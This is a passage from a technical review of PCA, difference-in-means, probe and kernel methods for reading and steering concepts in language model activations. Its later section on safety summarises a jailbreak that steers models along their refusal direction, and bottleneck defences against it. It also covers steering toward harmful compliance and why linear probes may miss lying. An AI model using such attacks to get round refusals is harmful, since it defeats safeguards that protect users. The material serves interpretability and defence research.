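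With other kinds of noise, the second term can determine which direction PCA returns. Suppose δ has a squared length of 4, and the pairs also differ randomly in tone, with a variance of 9 along a direction orthogonal to δ. PCA returns the tone direction because 9 is greater than 4, and collecting more pairs doesn't help. Averaging the differences mostly cancels the variation in tone. With 100 pairs, tone typically contributes 3/√100 = 0.3 to the average, while δ has length 2, so the average lies about 9° from δ.

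The table gives the angle between δ and the direction that each method returns with unlimited data. The squared length of δ is 4 throughout.

| Noise in the differences | PCA, random signs | PCA, same sign, mean subtracted | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance variance 1 | 0° | 90° | 0° |
| Nuisance variance 9 | 90° | 90° | 0° |
| Variance 1 along δ and 4 along the nuisance, covariance 1 | 32° | 73° | 0° |

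In the last row, the noise along δ is correlated with the nuisance, so PCA returns a mixture of the two.

In the middle column, subtracting the mean has removed δ and left only the noise. This mistake is easy to make because standard PCA software, including scikit-learn, subtracts the mean automatically. Im and Li (2025) note in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that in the extreme case where every difference equals δ exactly, no variance remains and the first component is undefined.

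Random signs avoid this, and so does leaving out the mean subtraction. One version of the software framework *EasySteer* (2025) avoids it by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members. Each pair then contributes half its difference once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the overall mean is zero and centring doesn't remove δ. The other version runs PCA on the raw differences, which works only if the PCA routine doesn't centre them.

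### PCA without a clear contrast

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, using two layers from each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them responses that another language model had written to include the concept and half ordinary responses. The detection test also included text that lacked the concept but could be mistaken for it, such as text using a related word in a different sense.

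To test steering, they added each direction to the activations while the model followed general instructions. A language model gave each response three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

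| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The harmonic mean is zero if any of the three scores is zero and at least 1 otherwise, so PCA's average of 0.105 means that at most about one response in ten scored above zero on all three. For the difference in means, at most about one in four did. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than either method.

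Wu and colleagues ran PCA on the positive examples alone, after subtracting their mean, so the shift between positive and negative examples was not in the data. For LAT, they paired activations at random without regard to labels, which weakens the contrast. If Δ is the difference between the group means and W is the covariance within each group, the average outer product of the differences is

one example from each group: ΔΔᵀ + 2W

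random pairs: ½ΔΔᵀ + 2W.

Random pairing halves the contribution of the shift between groups because half of the pairs contain two examples from the same group. This may explain why LAT did better than PCA but worse than the difference in means. However, Wu and colleagues found no significant change when they ran PCA on all the examples, so other variation probably outweighed the shift even when it was present.

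A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, so many of the concepts were recognisable from vocabulary. A high detection score on this benchmark is therefore limited evidence that a direction captures anything more abstract. The ranking also depends on how well each method is set up. Sparse autoencoders did poorly in the original comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, and the autoencoders then steered almost as well as a fine-tuning baseline.

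### PCA with the shared shift removed

Im and Li tested seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, including refusal, wealth seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the intended answer 75% of the time on average when they steered with the difference in means, compared with 57% for a classifier's weights and 53% for PCA on the paired differences. For refusal, adding the PCA vector gave the refusing answer an average probability of 64%, and subtracting it gave 63%, so the vector had almost no effect. With the difference in means, the probabilities were 88% and 23%.

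This comparison probably understates what PCA can do. Im and Li write that PCA is undefined when all the differences are identical, which implies that they subtracted the mean difference and so removed the shift that the differences share. The PCA vectors also had length 1 and were multiplied by at most 3, while the difference in means kept its natural length, so the PCA vectors may have been too short as well as pointing in the wrong direction. In a plot for corrigibility, the two groups of activations differed along a direction nearly orthogonal to the PCA vector, so the direction was at least part of the problem. The classifier's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference in means but was much shorter.

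When GPT-4 rated free-form answers, the difference in means had the largest effect for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three. For corrigibility, the gap in ratings between adding and subtracting the vector was 7.6 points on a scale from 1 to 10 with the classifier, and 2.3 with the difference in means. PCA on the differences never changed the rating by more than half a point, and for three behaviours the change was in the wrong direction.

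Im and Li also prove that the difference in means is the best constant vector for moving negative activations towards their positive partners. It minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², where h₊ and h₋ are the two activations in a pair and v is the steering vector. This holds for any set of pairs, because a mean minimises average squared error. But the theorem only covers distances between activations at one layer, and a smaller distance doesn't guarantee better behaviour. When the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer, adding the difference in means lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour, while the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12 points.

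### PCA on labelled pairs

PCA does almost as well as methods that use labels when its data contain the full contrast. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, compared five ways to extract directions for 512 concepts (fears, moods, places, kinds of expert and personas). They gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 prompts per concept, half of which began with an instruction, such as to play someone afraid of marriage. For PCA, they paired each prompt that had the instruction with a random one that didn't, and took the leading direction of the differences.

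GPT-4o judged whether the steered model's answers showed the concept. PCA succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the difference in means, 69.7% for logistic regression, 50.8% for linear regression, and 78.2% for recursive feature machines, a supervised kernel method. For every method, the researchers kept the best score across several steering strengths for each question, which inflates the rates.

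Davarmanesh and colleagues tried six ways of choosing which token's activation to use, and the average success rates of PCA and the difference in means were never more than 1.2 points apart. The formula above predicts this when ΔΔᵀ is much larger than 2W, which was probably the case here because all the prompts ended in the same few tokens and the added instruction shifted the activations at those tokens in a similar way. The choice of token mattered far more than the choice between these two methods. PCA's success rate ranged from 24% to 49% across four fixed tokens, and rose to 74% when the researchers chose, at each layer, the token that attended most to the instruction.

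PCA in this study uses labels to determine which activations go into each pair, so it is not unsupervised. By contrast, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists PCA among methods that need no contrasting data. Readers can therefore learn little from a benchmark result for "PCA" unless they know which matrix the researchers decomposed.

Labels can also be graded instead of binary. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the binary labels with a measure of the attention from each prompt's chosen token to the instruction. Linear regression improved from 51% to 84%, and recursive feature machines from 78% to 95%. PCA and the difference in means, as usually defined, can't use graded labels.

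### Side effects and the choice of intervention

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of steering as well as the intended change. They steered models to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then tested them on 17 datasets that also covered reasoning, sycophancy, morality and political views. Each score in the table is the improvement in the target behaviour divided by the typical size of the changes elsewhere, so a higher score means a better trade-off. The models in the table are Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

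| Direction and intervention | Harmful compliance, Llama | Harmful compliance, Qwen | Hallucination, Llama | Hallucination, Qwen | Bias, Llama | Bias, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, removed | 6.50 | 4.48 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
| Difference in means, added | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| PCA, added | 0.53 | 0.19 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 2.12 | 5.18 |
| LAT, added | −0.28 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 1.40 | 8.70 |

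For harmful compliance, the difference in means looks far better than PCA in the first row and about the same in the second. In the first row, the researchers removed the direction from the activations at every layer, while in the second and third they added a multiple of it at one layer. This suggests that the intervention matters more than the method of extraction, but the second row also used multiple-choice prompts and steered fewer tokens, which could explain some of the difference.

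The additive methods may also have been too weak. Siu and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1 and tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. Davarmanesh and colleagues generally set their lowest strength at the point where the response first changed. That strength was 6 for the Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and 15 for the one with 32 billion, even though the team steered almost every layer. Removing a direction avoids this problem because the size of the change adjusts to each activation.

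PCA had the best trade-off of all the methods for hallucination in Llama, and LAT had the best for bias in Qwen. This trade-off is a ratio of improvement to side effects, so a method that improves little can still score well if its side effects are small enough. Siu and colleagues note that LAT's effect on bias was small.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the linear probe almost tied for first at detection. PCA was much worse at detection but slightly better at steering. Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness, described earlier, show a similar gap between probes and differences in means.

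Part of the reason is that a detector has to cancel noise. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is s + e, where s is the strength of the concept and e is noise, and a second coordinate contains only e. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers s exactly, so the best detector points along (1, −1). Steering along that direction changes the second coordinate as much as the first, even though the second has nothing to do with the concept. Steering along (1, 0), which is the difference in means, raises s and changes nothing else. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues described the same problem in brain imaging, where researchers had been reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the signal was.

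More generally, for two Gaussian groups with the same covariance W, the best linear detector points along W⁻¹Δ. This matches the direction of Δ only if Δ is an eigenvector of W, which is always true when the noise is isotropic. The gap between detection and steering should therefore vary with the concept and the layer.

Even the exact difference in means may steer poorly, because the effect also depends on how later layers process the changed activations. The best steering direction in Wu and colleagues' comparison was trained for detection and steering together. It scored 0.938 at detection and 0.543 at steering, more than twice the steering score of the difference in means.

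PCA has sometimes been the best method for steering image models. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that PCA steered best on a test with corruptions such as blur, while LAT steered best on one with watermarked images. Simple statistical methods like these often steered better on such tests even though they scored lower at detection. Blurring an image changes much of what a model represents about it, which may produce enough variance for PCA to find the right direction without labels.

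### Searching for what a model knows

For some properties, nobody has reliable labels. Researchers can label statements by what they themselves believe, but a model may know something they don't. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a model's knowledge without labels. They completed each question once with "Yes" and once with "No" and compared the activations. The difference for question i can be written as

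δ + yᵢt + εᵢ,

where δ is the effect of the words themselves, t is the effect of a completion being true rather than false, and yᵢ is 1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is correct.

Burns and colleagues deliberately removed the shared shift δ by subtracting the mean "Yes" activation from the "Yes" activations and the mean "No" activation from the "No" activations. The truth term remains because its sign varies from question to question, and PCA can find t if nothing else varies more. Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead trained a probe to give the two completions probabilities that add up to 1. In their experiments, PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS.

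Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that both methods can find something other than knowledge. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. PCA's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), but it identified the added word with high accuracy. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, PCA predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Logistic regression with labels still worked well.

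Subtler distractions had less effect on PCA. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. PCA still classified most company texts correctly, whereas almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers instead. Ordinary changes of wording also affected PCA, which became more accurate on a test of common misconceptions when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally.

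PCA may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction might only reflect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the completion. Separately from this example, they prove that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe predicts that property and satisfies the CCS objective perfectly. Requiring consistent probabilities therefore can't single out knowledge, and PCA lacks even that requirement.

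To reduce the effect of the simpler distractions, Walter Laurito and colleagues proposed in 2024 grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately before the search. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the difference between them, just as Burns and colleagues removed δ. The method made unsupervised probes substantially better at finding the intended answer among distractions. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish what the model knows from what a character the model is simulating would believe.

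### When PCA is the better choice

PCA is still useful when there are no labels, as in the search for poisoned training images. It finds a candidate direction, but someone then has to work out what that direction tracks. A small labelled sample is often enough for that, even one too small to train a good probe.

PCA can also show that a property needs more than one direction. Suppose half of the pairs shift by a vector a and the other half by a vector b of the same length, at right angles to a. The difference in means is (a + b)/2, which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each shift. PCA on randomly signed differences gives two equally large components, which span the same plane as a and b but need not line up with either. If the second half shifted by −a instead, the difference in means would be zero, but PCA would still recover a.

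Finally, researchers can use PCA to remove nuisance variance before they use another method to find the property of interest. In the earlier example with a nuisance variance of 9, a researcher could run PCA on pairs that differ only in tone, find the nuisance direction and project it out of the original pairs. PCA on those pairs would then return δ. Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned their emotion vectors in a similar way. But if the nuisance direction and δ have a cosine of 0.5, the projection also removes a quarter of the squared length of δ.

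## Which learned structures are curved, and what do straight directions miss?

PCA, linear probes and differences in means all look for straight directions, so they can miss learned structure in three ways. First, the activations for a concept may lie along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. PCA can then find the subspace that contains the curve, but the components don't show how position along the curve relates to the concept. Second, a property may depend on a combination of two others, as in exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. No direction then separates true from false, even if each condition has its own direction. Third, a network may store information in the size of an activation, or in dependence between directions that doesn't appear in the covariance matrix, as in the spiked cumulant model described earlier.

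### The circle of weekdays

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The covariance matrix then has 1/2 in both diagonal entries and zero elsewhere. Two components explain all of the variance, so PCA finds the plane of the circle. But the two variances are equal, so the choice of axes within that plane is arbitrary, and neither component has a meaning of its own.

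Projecting a day onto one direction gives the cosine of the angle between them. The table shows these cosines for Monday's direction and for a direction a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday.

| Day | Score towards Monday | Score a quarter of the way to Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.78 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.97 |
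| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The first direction gives the same score to Tuesday and Sunday, to Wednesday and Saturday, and to Thursday and Friday. The second gives every day a different score but puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. A threshold on a single direction can still pick out Monday, or any run of consecutive days such as the weekend, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

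Steering activations is harder than reading them. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday, three days apart, is only 0.22 radii from the centre, so a straight path between them leaves the circle. Moving every day forward by three takes a rotation, which is a linear map but not the addition of a constant vector. If we add the Monday-to-Thursday vector to Tuesday, we get a point 1.76 radii from the centre whose angle is closest to Thursday's, not Friday's.

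Real models contain circles like this. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for them using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They grouped SAE directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the result. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing the cosine narrows the sine down to two values. They found circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

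The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, which sets the radius of the circle, so the structure resembled a cone. Someone who examined only the first component would have missed the order of the days.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 weekday problems and 143 month problems. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, so a model can have them without being able to do the arithmetic.

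In the two larger models, they took the first five components of the activations at the day or month token and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They then moved the point on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components, but the comparison is uneven because they left the rest of the activation unchanged when they replaced the components. When they tried a grid of radii and angles in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

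This is strong evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but it doesn't establish that they add days by rotating around it. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

When the days of the week form a circle in a PCA plot, the plot doesn't show whether the space between them means anything. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

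In one experiment, researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, then moved an activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, near the end of the model, the output changed more smoothly, which may explain why earlier work found that steering changed the output smoothly.

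Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy". Neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute. An equally large move along a separate early-to-late direction, outside the plane of the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

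When a prompt was uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations moved from one day's position towards the centre and didn't fill the gap between the days. With the two days equally likely, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt committed to one day. The distance from the centre therefore carries information, and a straight path from Monday to Thursday would change that distance as well as the day.

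Gupta and colleagues also examined natural web text, where activations for the same day of the week were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted this shared shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven clusters.

The time and uncertainty experiments are the most convincing evidence. Low sensitivity near each day is weaker evidence, because much of the pattern comes from changes in the model's scores for the day names. Days are also discrete, so we can infer little from this result about continuous concepts such as colour.

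### Numbers, counts and years

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that language models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a line with a circle. In a simple example with coordinates (n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)), position along the line gives the size of n, and position around the circle gives its last digit. A direction fitted to n would recover the size but miss the circle.

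The most detailed account of a curve in a production model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line will break, but it receives tokens and cannot see the page.

A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so by this measure a straight direction misses almost nothing. If counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, the probe's typical error would be about five characters, roughly the same as that of a classifier with a separate output for each count.

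Yet the average activations for the 150 counts trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six principal components are needed to cover 95% of the variance among them. Gurnee and colleagues found that deleting the leading components greatly increased the model's prediction error only when the next token was a line break. Within the six-dimensional subspace, replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model broke the line. PCA found a subspace with a causal effect, but the variances alone didn't explain why the model needed six dimensions to store one number.

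Some learned structures are curved partly because a curve can keep many positions distinguishable while their vectors stay similar in length. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable positions would require some vectors to be far longer than others, and normalisation would remove much of that difference.

Curvature also helps with computation, because attention compares vectors by their inner products. If the model stored both the character count i and the line width k along straight lines, the inner product would be proportional to i × k, which grows as either increases and has no peak where the two match. On a circle, the inner product of points at angles a and b is cos(a − b), which is largest when the angles are equal. Rotating one of the circles moves that peak, so an attention head can respond most strongly when the count is a few characters short of the line width.

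Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare the number of characters in the current line with the line width. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for matching counts and widths had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After one of these heads transformed the vectors, those for counts slightly below a given width had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the vector for that width. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain in the line. The linear probe reads the count accurately but does not reveal this comparison.

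Other ordered quantities don't all have the same geometry. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, ran PCA on average activations for each value in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B:

| Quantity | Components needed for 90% of variance |
|---|---|
| Bracket nesting depth | 1 |
| Table column | 1 |
| Code indentation | 2–3 |
| Table row | 1–4 |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 4–5 |

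The single component for bracket depth may mostly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets", which would make the result less impressive than it looks. At one layer of the smallest model, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 differed. Probes predicted the exact depth of held-out tokens only 53–57% of the time, though chance was about 9%.

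The averages for numbers didn't follow a clear order. This doesn't contradict the helix, because Bassi and Tomar grouped numbers by power of ten, and averaging within those groups would cancel out any circle that encodes the last digit. When they swapped the three leading directions between tokens with different values, a probe's accuracy at reading the quantity fell at least 28 times as much as when they swapped random directions. They didn't test whether the swaps changed the model's output.

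Averaging also requires many examples of each value. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, proposes an alternative for continuous values. It assumes that an activation x is the sum of a point on the curve, which depends only on the concept's value z, and everything else the model represents. The method looks for a function f and a direction w such that

f(z) ≈ w·x + b,

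with f scaled to have mean zero and variance 1. It then looks for another function, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the activations no longer predict new functions well. On the weekday circle, it would find the cosine and the sine. A final regression finds the directions in which the model encodes these functions, which gives the shape of the curve.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using the titles and creators of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The activations predicted several functions of the release year, some more accurately than they predicted the year itself. Combinations of the first five functions roughly separated the decades. Adding vectors that follow the curve changed the release years the model gave, so the curve affects the model's behaviour.

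The method needs labelled values and assumes that the release year is independent of everything else in the activation. Genres and names change over the decades, so the recovered curve may also reflect them. Modell considers such curves compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, because the functions can still be read along straight directions. Engels and colleagues similarly describe their circles as linear, in that they lie in a small linear subspace, but not one-dimensional.

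Straight structure is also common. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify relations such as "above" and "left of" in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The linear probes were nearly perfect and did as well as the non-linear ones.

The evidence that the relations combine by addition is weaker. If they do, the vector for "diagonally above and right" should match the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". The average angle between a diagonal vector and the matching sum was 6° in the PCA subspace but 67° in the full activation space. Projecting onto a few components removed most of the disagreement, so the additive geometry describes only part of the activation.

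### Combinations of two properties

The simplest example of XOR has four points, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with each point's label equal to the product of its coordinates. Each coordinate has its own direction, and two principal components explain all of the variance. But the difference in means between the two classes is zero, and the best linear classifier gets only three of the four points right. If the network computed the product and stored it along a third direction, a linear probe would classify all four correctly.

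In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the Othello model described earlier and needed non-linear probes to recover the board. Linear probes worked well only after Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the labels in 2023 from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move.

A piece's colour is determined by an XOR of its ownership ("mine" or "yours") and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. Over a whole game, colour is almost uncorrelated with ownership, because the turn alternates. A researcher who used positions from only one player's turns could read both colour and ownership from the same linear direction.

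A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. A non-linear probe's success is also ambiguous, because if the activations contain m and t, the probe can multiply them itself even if the model never multiplies them.

Networks often compute the combination when the task requires it. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, for example, the hard feature was XOR with four inputs, and the trained networks made it linearly readable by their last hidden layer. A linear probe is more likely to miss an XOR property at an earlier layer, or one that the task doesn't require.

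### Information stored in magnitudes

The clearest exception to linear coding is in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as their memory. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks represented each token by a direction and its position by the vector's size along that direction. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network must peel off one layer to reach the next.

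Suppose a network stores three tokens, each either A or B, in one coordinate. An A adds 1 if it comes first, 0.1 if second and 0.01 if third, while a B adds nothing. The sequence A, B, A gives 1.01. All eight sequences lie on a line, so PCA finds one component with 100% of the variance. A threshold of 0.5 identifies the first token in every sequence. But the third token is A at 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 and 1.11, and B at 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. These values alternate, so the best single threshold identifies the third token in only five of the eight sequences.

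The network decodes its memory in order. It outputs the token with the largest magnitude, receives that token as its next input, and subtracts it from the memory. The next token then has the largest magnitude.

To test this explanation, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace individual tokens in the memory and checked whether the network then produced the intended sequence. They compared three hypotheses: the network stores each position in its own subspace, stores each pair of neighbouring tokens in its own subspace, or scales token vectors by position.

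| Size of memory vector | Subspace per position (% correct) | Subspace per pair | Scaled token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Scaling worked in networks of every size, including large ones that also had a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network relies on magnitudes. The evidence is stronger for the two smallest networks because both linear hypotheses failed almost completely in them.

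In networks of size 64, only probes that removed the tokens one by one could decode the sequence. A linear probe and a small neural network both failed when they had to predict the whole sequence at once, so switching to a non-linear probe would not have been enough.

The small networks probably use this code because they lack space. They have to distinguish 270 combinations of 30 tokens and nine positions in 64 dimensions, whereas an onion needs only 30 token directions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models are similarly short of space, since they store many features in a comparatively small residual stream. But they didn't test transformers, and the code suits a narrow set of tasks, those that recall items in a fixed order.

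### Can straight features rebuild a curve?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a linear account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They adopt the additive form of the linear representation hypothesis and assume that only a few features are active at a time. In their view, curves appear because the strengths of these one-dimensional features are correlated, even if their directions are unrelated.

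The weekday circle illustrates how this could work. Suppose each day has its own feature, and the seven feature directions are all at right angles to each other. On each day, that day's feature has strength 1 and the features for the days before and after it have strength 0.5. PCA on the seven resulting activations finds a perfect circle in its first two components, which explain 81% of the variance. The circle comes entirely from which features are active together, because the directions themselves are not arranged in a circle.

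Peng and colleagues report that small sets of SAE features recover curved structures for dates and colours in two large text-embedding models. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten features in Claude approximated the whole curve representing character counts, with two or three active at a time. They treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The features are easier to discover, but the curve makes it much easier to explain how an attention head compares two counts.

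The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share many features. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions had a close match in an SAE trained on another dataset, compared with a median of 1% for principal components. This comparison somewhat understates PCA's stability, because it includes all 3,072 or 4,096 components and counts those that have mixed with their neighbours as mismatches.

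These results don't settle whether curves or individual features are more fundamental. Peng and colleagues' proof that the set of features is unique assumes that features occur in every combination and with sufficiently varied strengths. It would not apply if neighbouring days' features always occurred in the same few proportions, as in the example. They also tested embedding models rather than residual streams, where researchers have found most of the curves.

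The theory also doesn't justify searching for a single direction. Seven straight features can together rebuild the weekday circle, but a researcher who looks at one of them learns only how close the current day is to that feature's day.

### How much of this concerns safety?

Most of the evidence concerns calendars, numbers, places and artificial tasks. None of these studies set out to test whether deception, refusal or harmfulness has a curved representation in an ordinary language model. Engels and colleagues didn't limit their search to particular topics, but they don't know why it found so few interpretable structures. They suggest that their method may have missed some, that others may need more than two dimensions, or that few exist. There is therefore very little direct evidence for or against curved safety concepts. Researchers can measure curvature by comparing distances along the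 data with straight-line distances, but PCA can also produce curves as artefacts.

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) tried to make models less linear in their representation of safety, to block a jailbreak that steers a model along its refusal direction. They modified three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each so that some information had to pass through fewer dimensions, then fine-tuned them to keep refusing harmful requests. One version compressed the vectors that one attention head per layer uses to compare tokens. The other inserted a bottleneck between two layers.

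In Llama 2, the attack reduced refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 3%. After fine-tuning with the bottleneck, the model still refused 95% under attack, compared with 55% after the same fine-tuning without it. Qwen 2 with the bottleneck refused only 23% under attack, though compressing the attention head raised this to 89%. That method damaged other abilities, and the modified Llama model did extremely poorly on mathematics problems and summarisation.

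It is less clear that the modified models represent safety non-linearly. Teo and colleagues suggest only a "potential" non-linear encoding, based on plots of the first two principal components in Llama 2. In these plots, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups before the modification and overlapped after it. Later components may still separate the groups, so a linear probe on all dimensions, tested on held-out prompts, would be a much better check.

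The theoretical argument doesn't show that the changes removed the linear representation. It gives an upper bound on how flexibly linear classifiers can fit data, which grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Reducing Llama's 4,096 dimensions to 2,048 lowers that bound by only 29%, and a smaller bound doesn't prevent one particular direction from separating safe and unsafe prompts. The experiments are better evidence that the changes weakened this attack than that they removed the linear representation.

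XOR may matter more for safety than circles do. A model lies when it asserts something it represents as false or denies something it represents as true. If it has one direction for what it represents as true and another for whether it is asserting or denying, lying is the XOR of the two. A linear probe could find lying only if the model also represented the mismatch. A dataset of only true and false assertions would hide this problem, because a truth direction would separate them perfectly. Adding denials of both true and false statements would expose it.

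## What does kernel PCA guarantee, and does it hold in high dimension?

To find curved structure, kernel PCA applies a fixed non-linear map to every activation and then runs ordinary PCA on the results. The map can turn a curve or an XOR pattern in activation space into a straight direction. *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) introduced the method and showed how to run it even when the mapped vectors have billions of coordinates.

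### The algorithm

Ordinary PCA needs only the inner products between centred activations. For the four activations in the first worked example, these inner products form the following table, called the Gram matrix:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |

Its non-zero eigenvalues are 40 and 10. Dividing by the number of activations gives 10 and 2.5, the same variances as before. Kernel PCA replaces the inner product with a kernel k(x, y), which equals the inner product of x and y after the non-linear map. The steps are:

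1. Compute the n-by-n matrix K with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ).
2. Centre it. The mapped activations rarely have mean zero, and nobody can subtract a mean from vectors they never write down. The same effect comes from K̃ = K − JK − KJ + JKJ, where every entry of J is 1/n.
3. Solve K̃α = nλα. Each λ is the variance along one component, and the n numbers in α describe that component as a weighted sum of the centred mapped activations. Rescale α so that nλ(α·α) = 1, which gives the component length 1.
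4. Score a new activation x as Σ αᵢ k̃(xᵢ, x), where k̃ is the kernel after the same centring.

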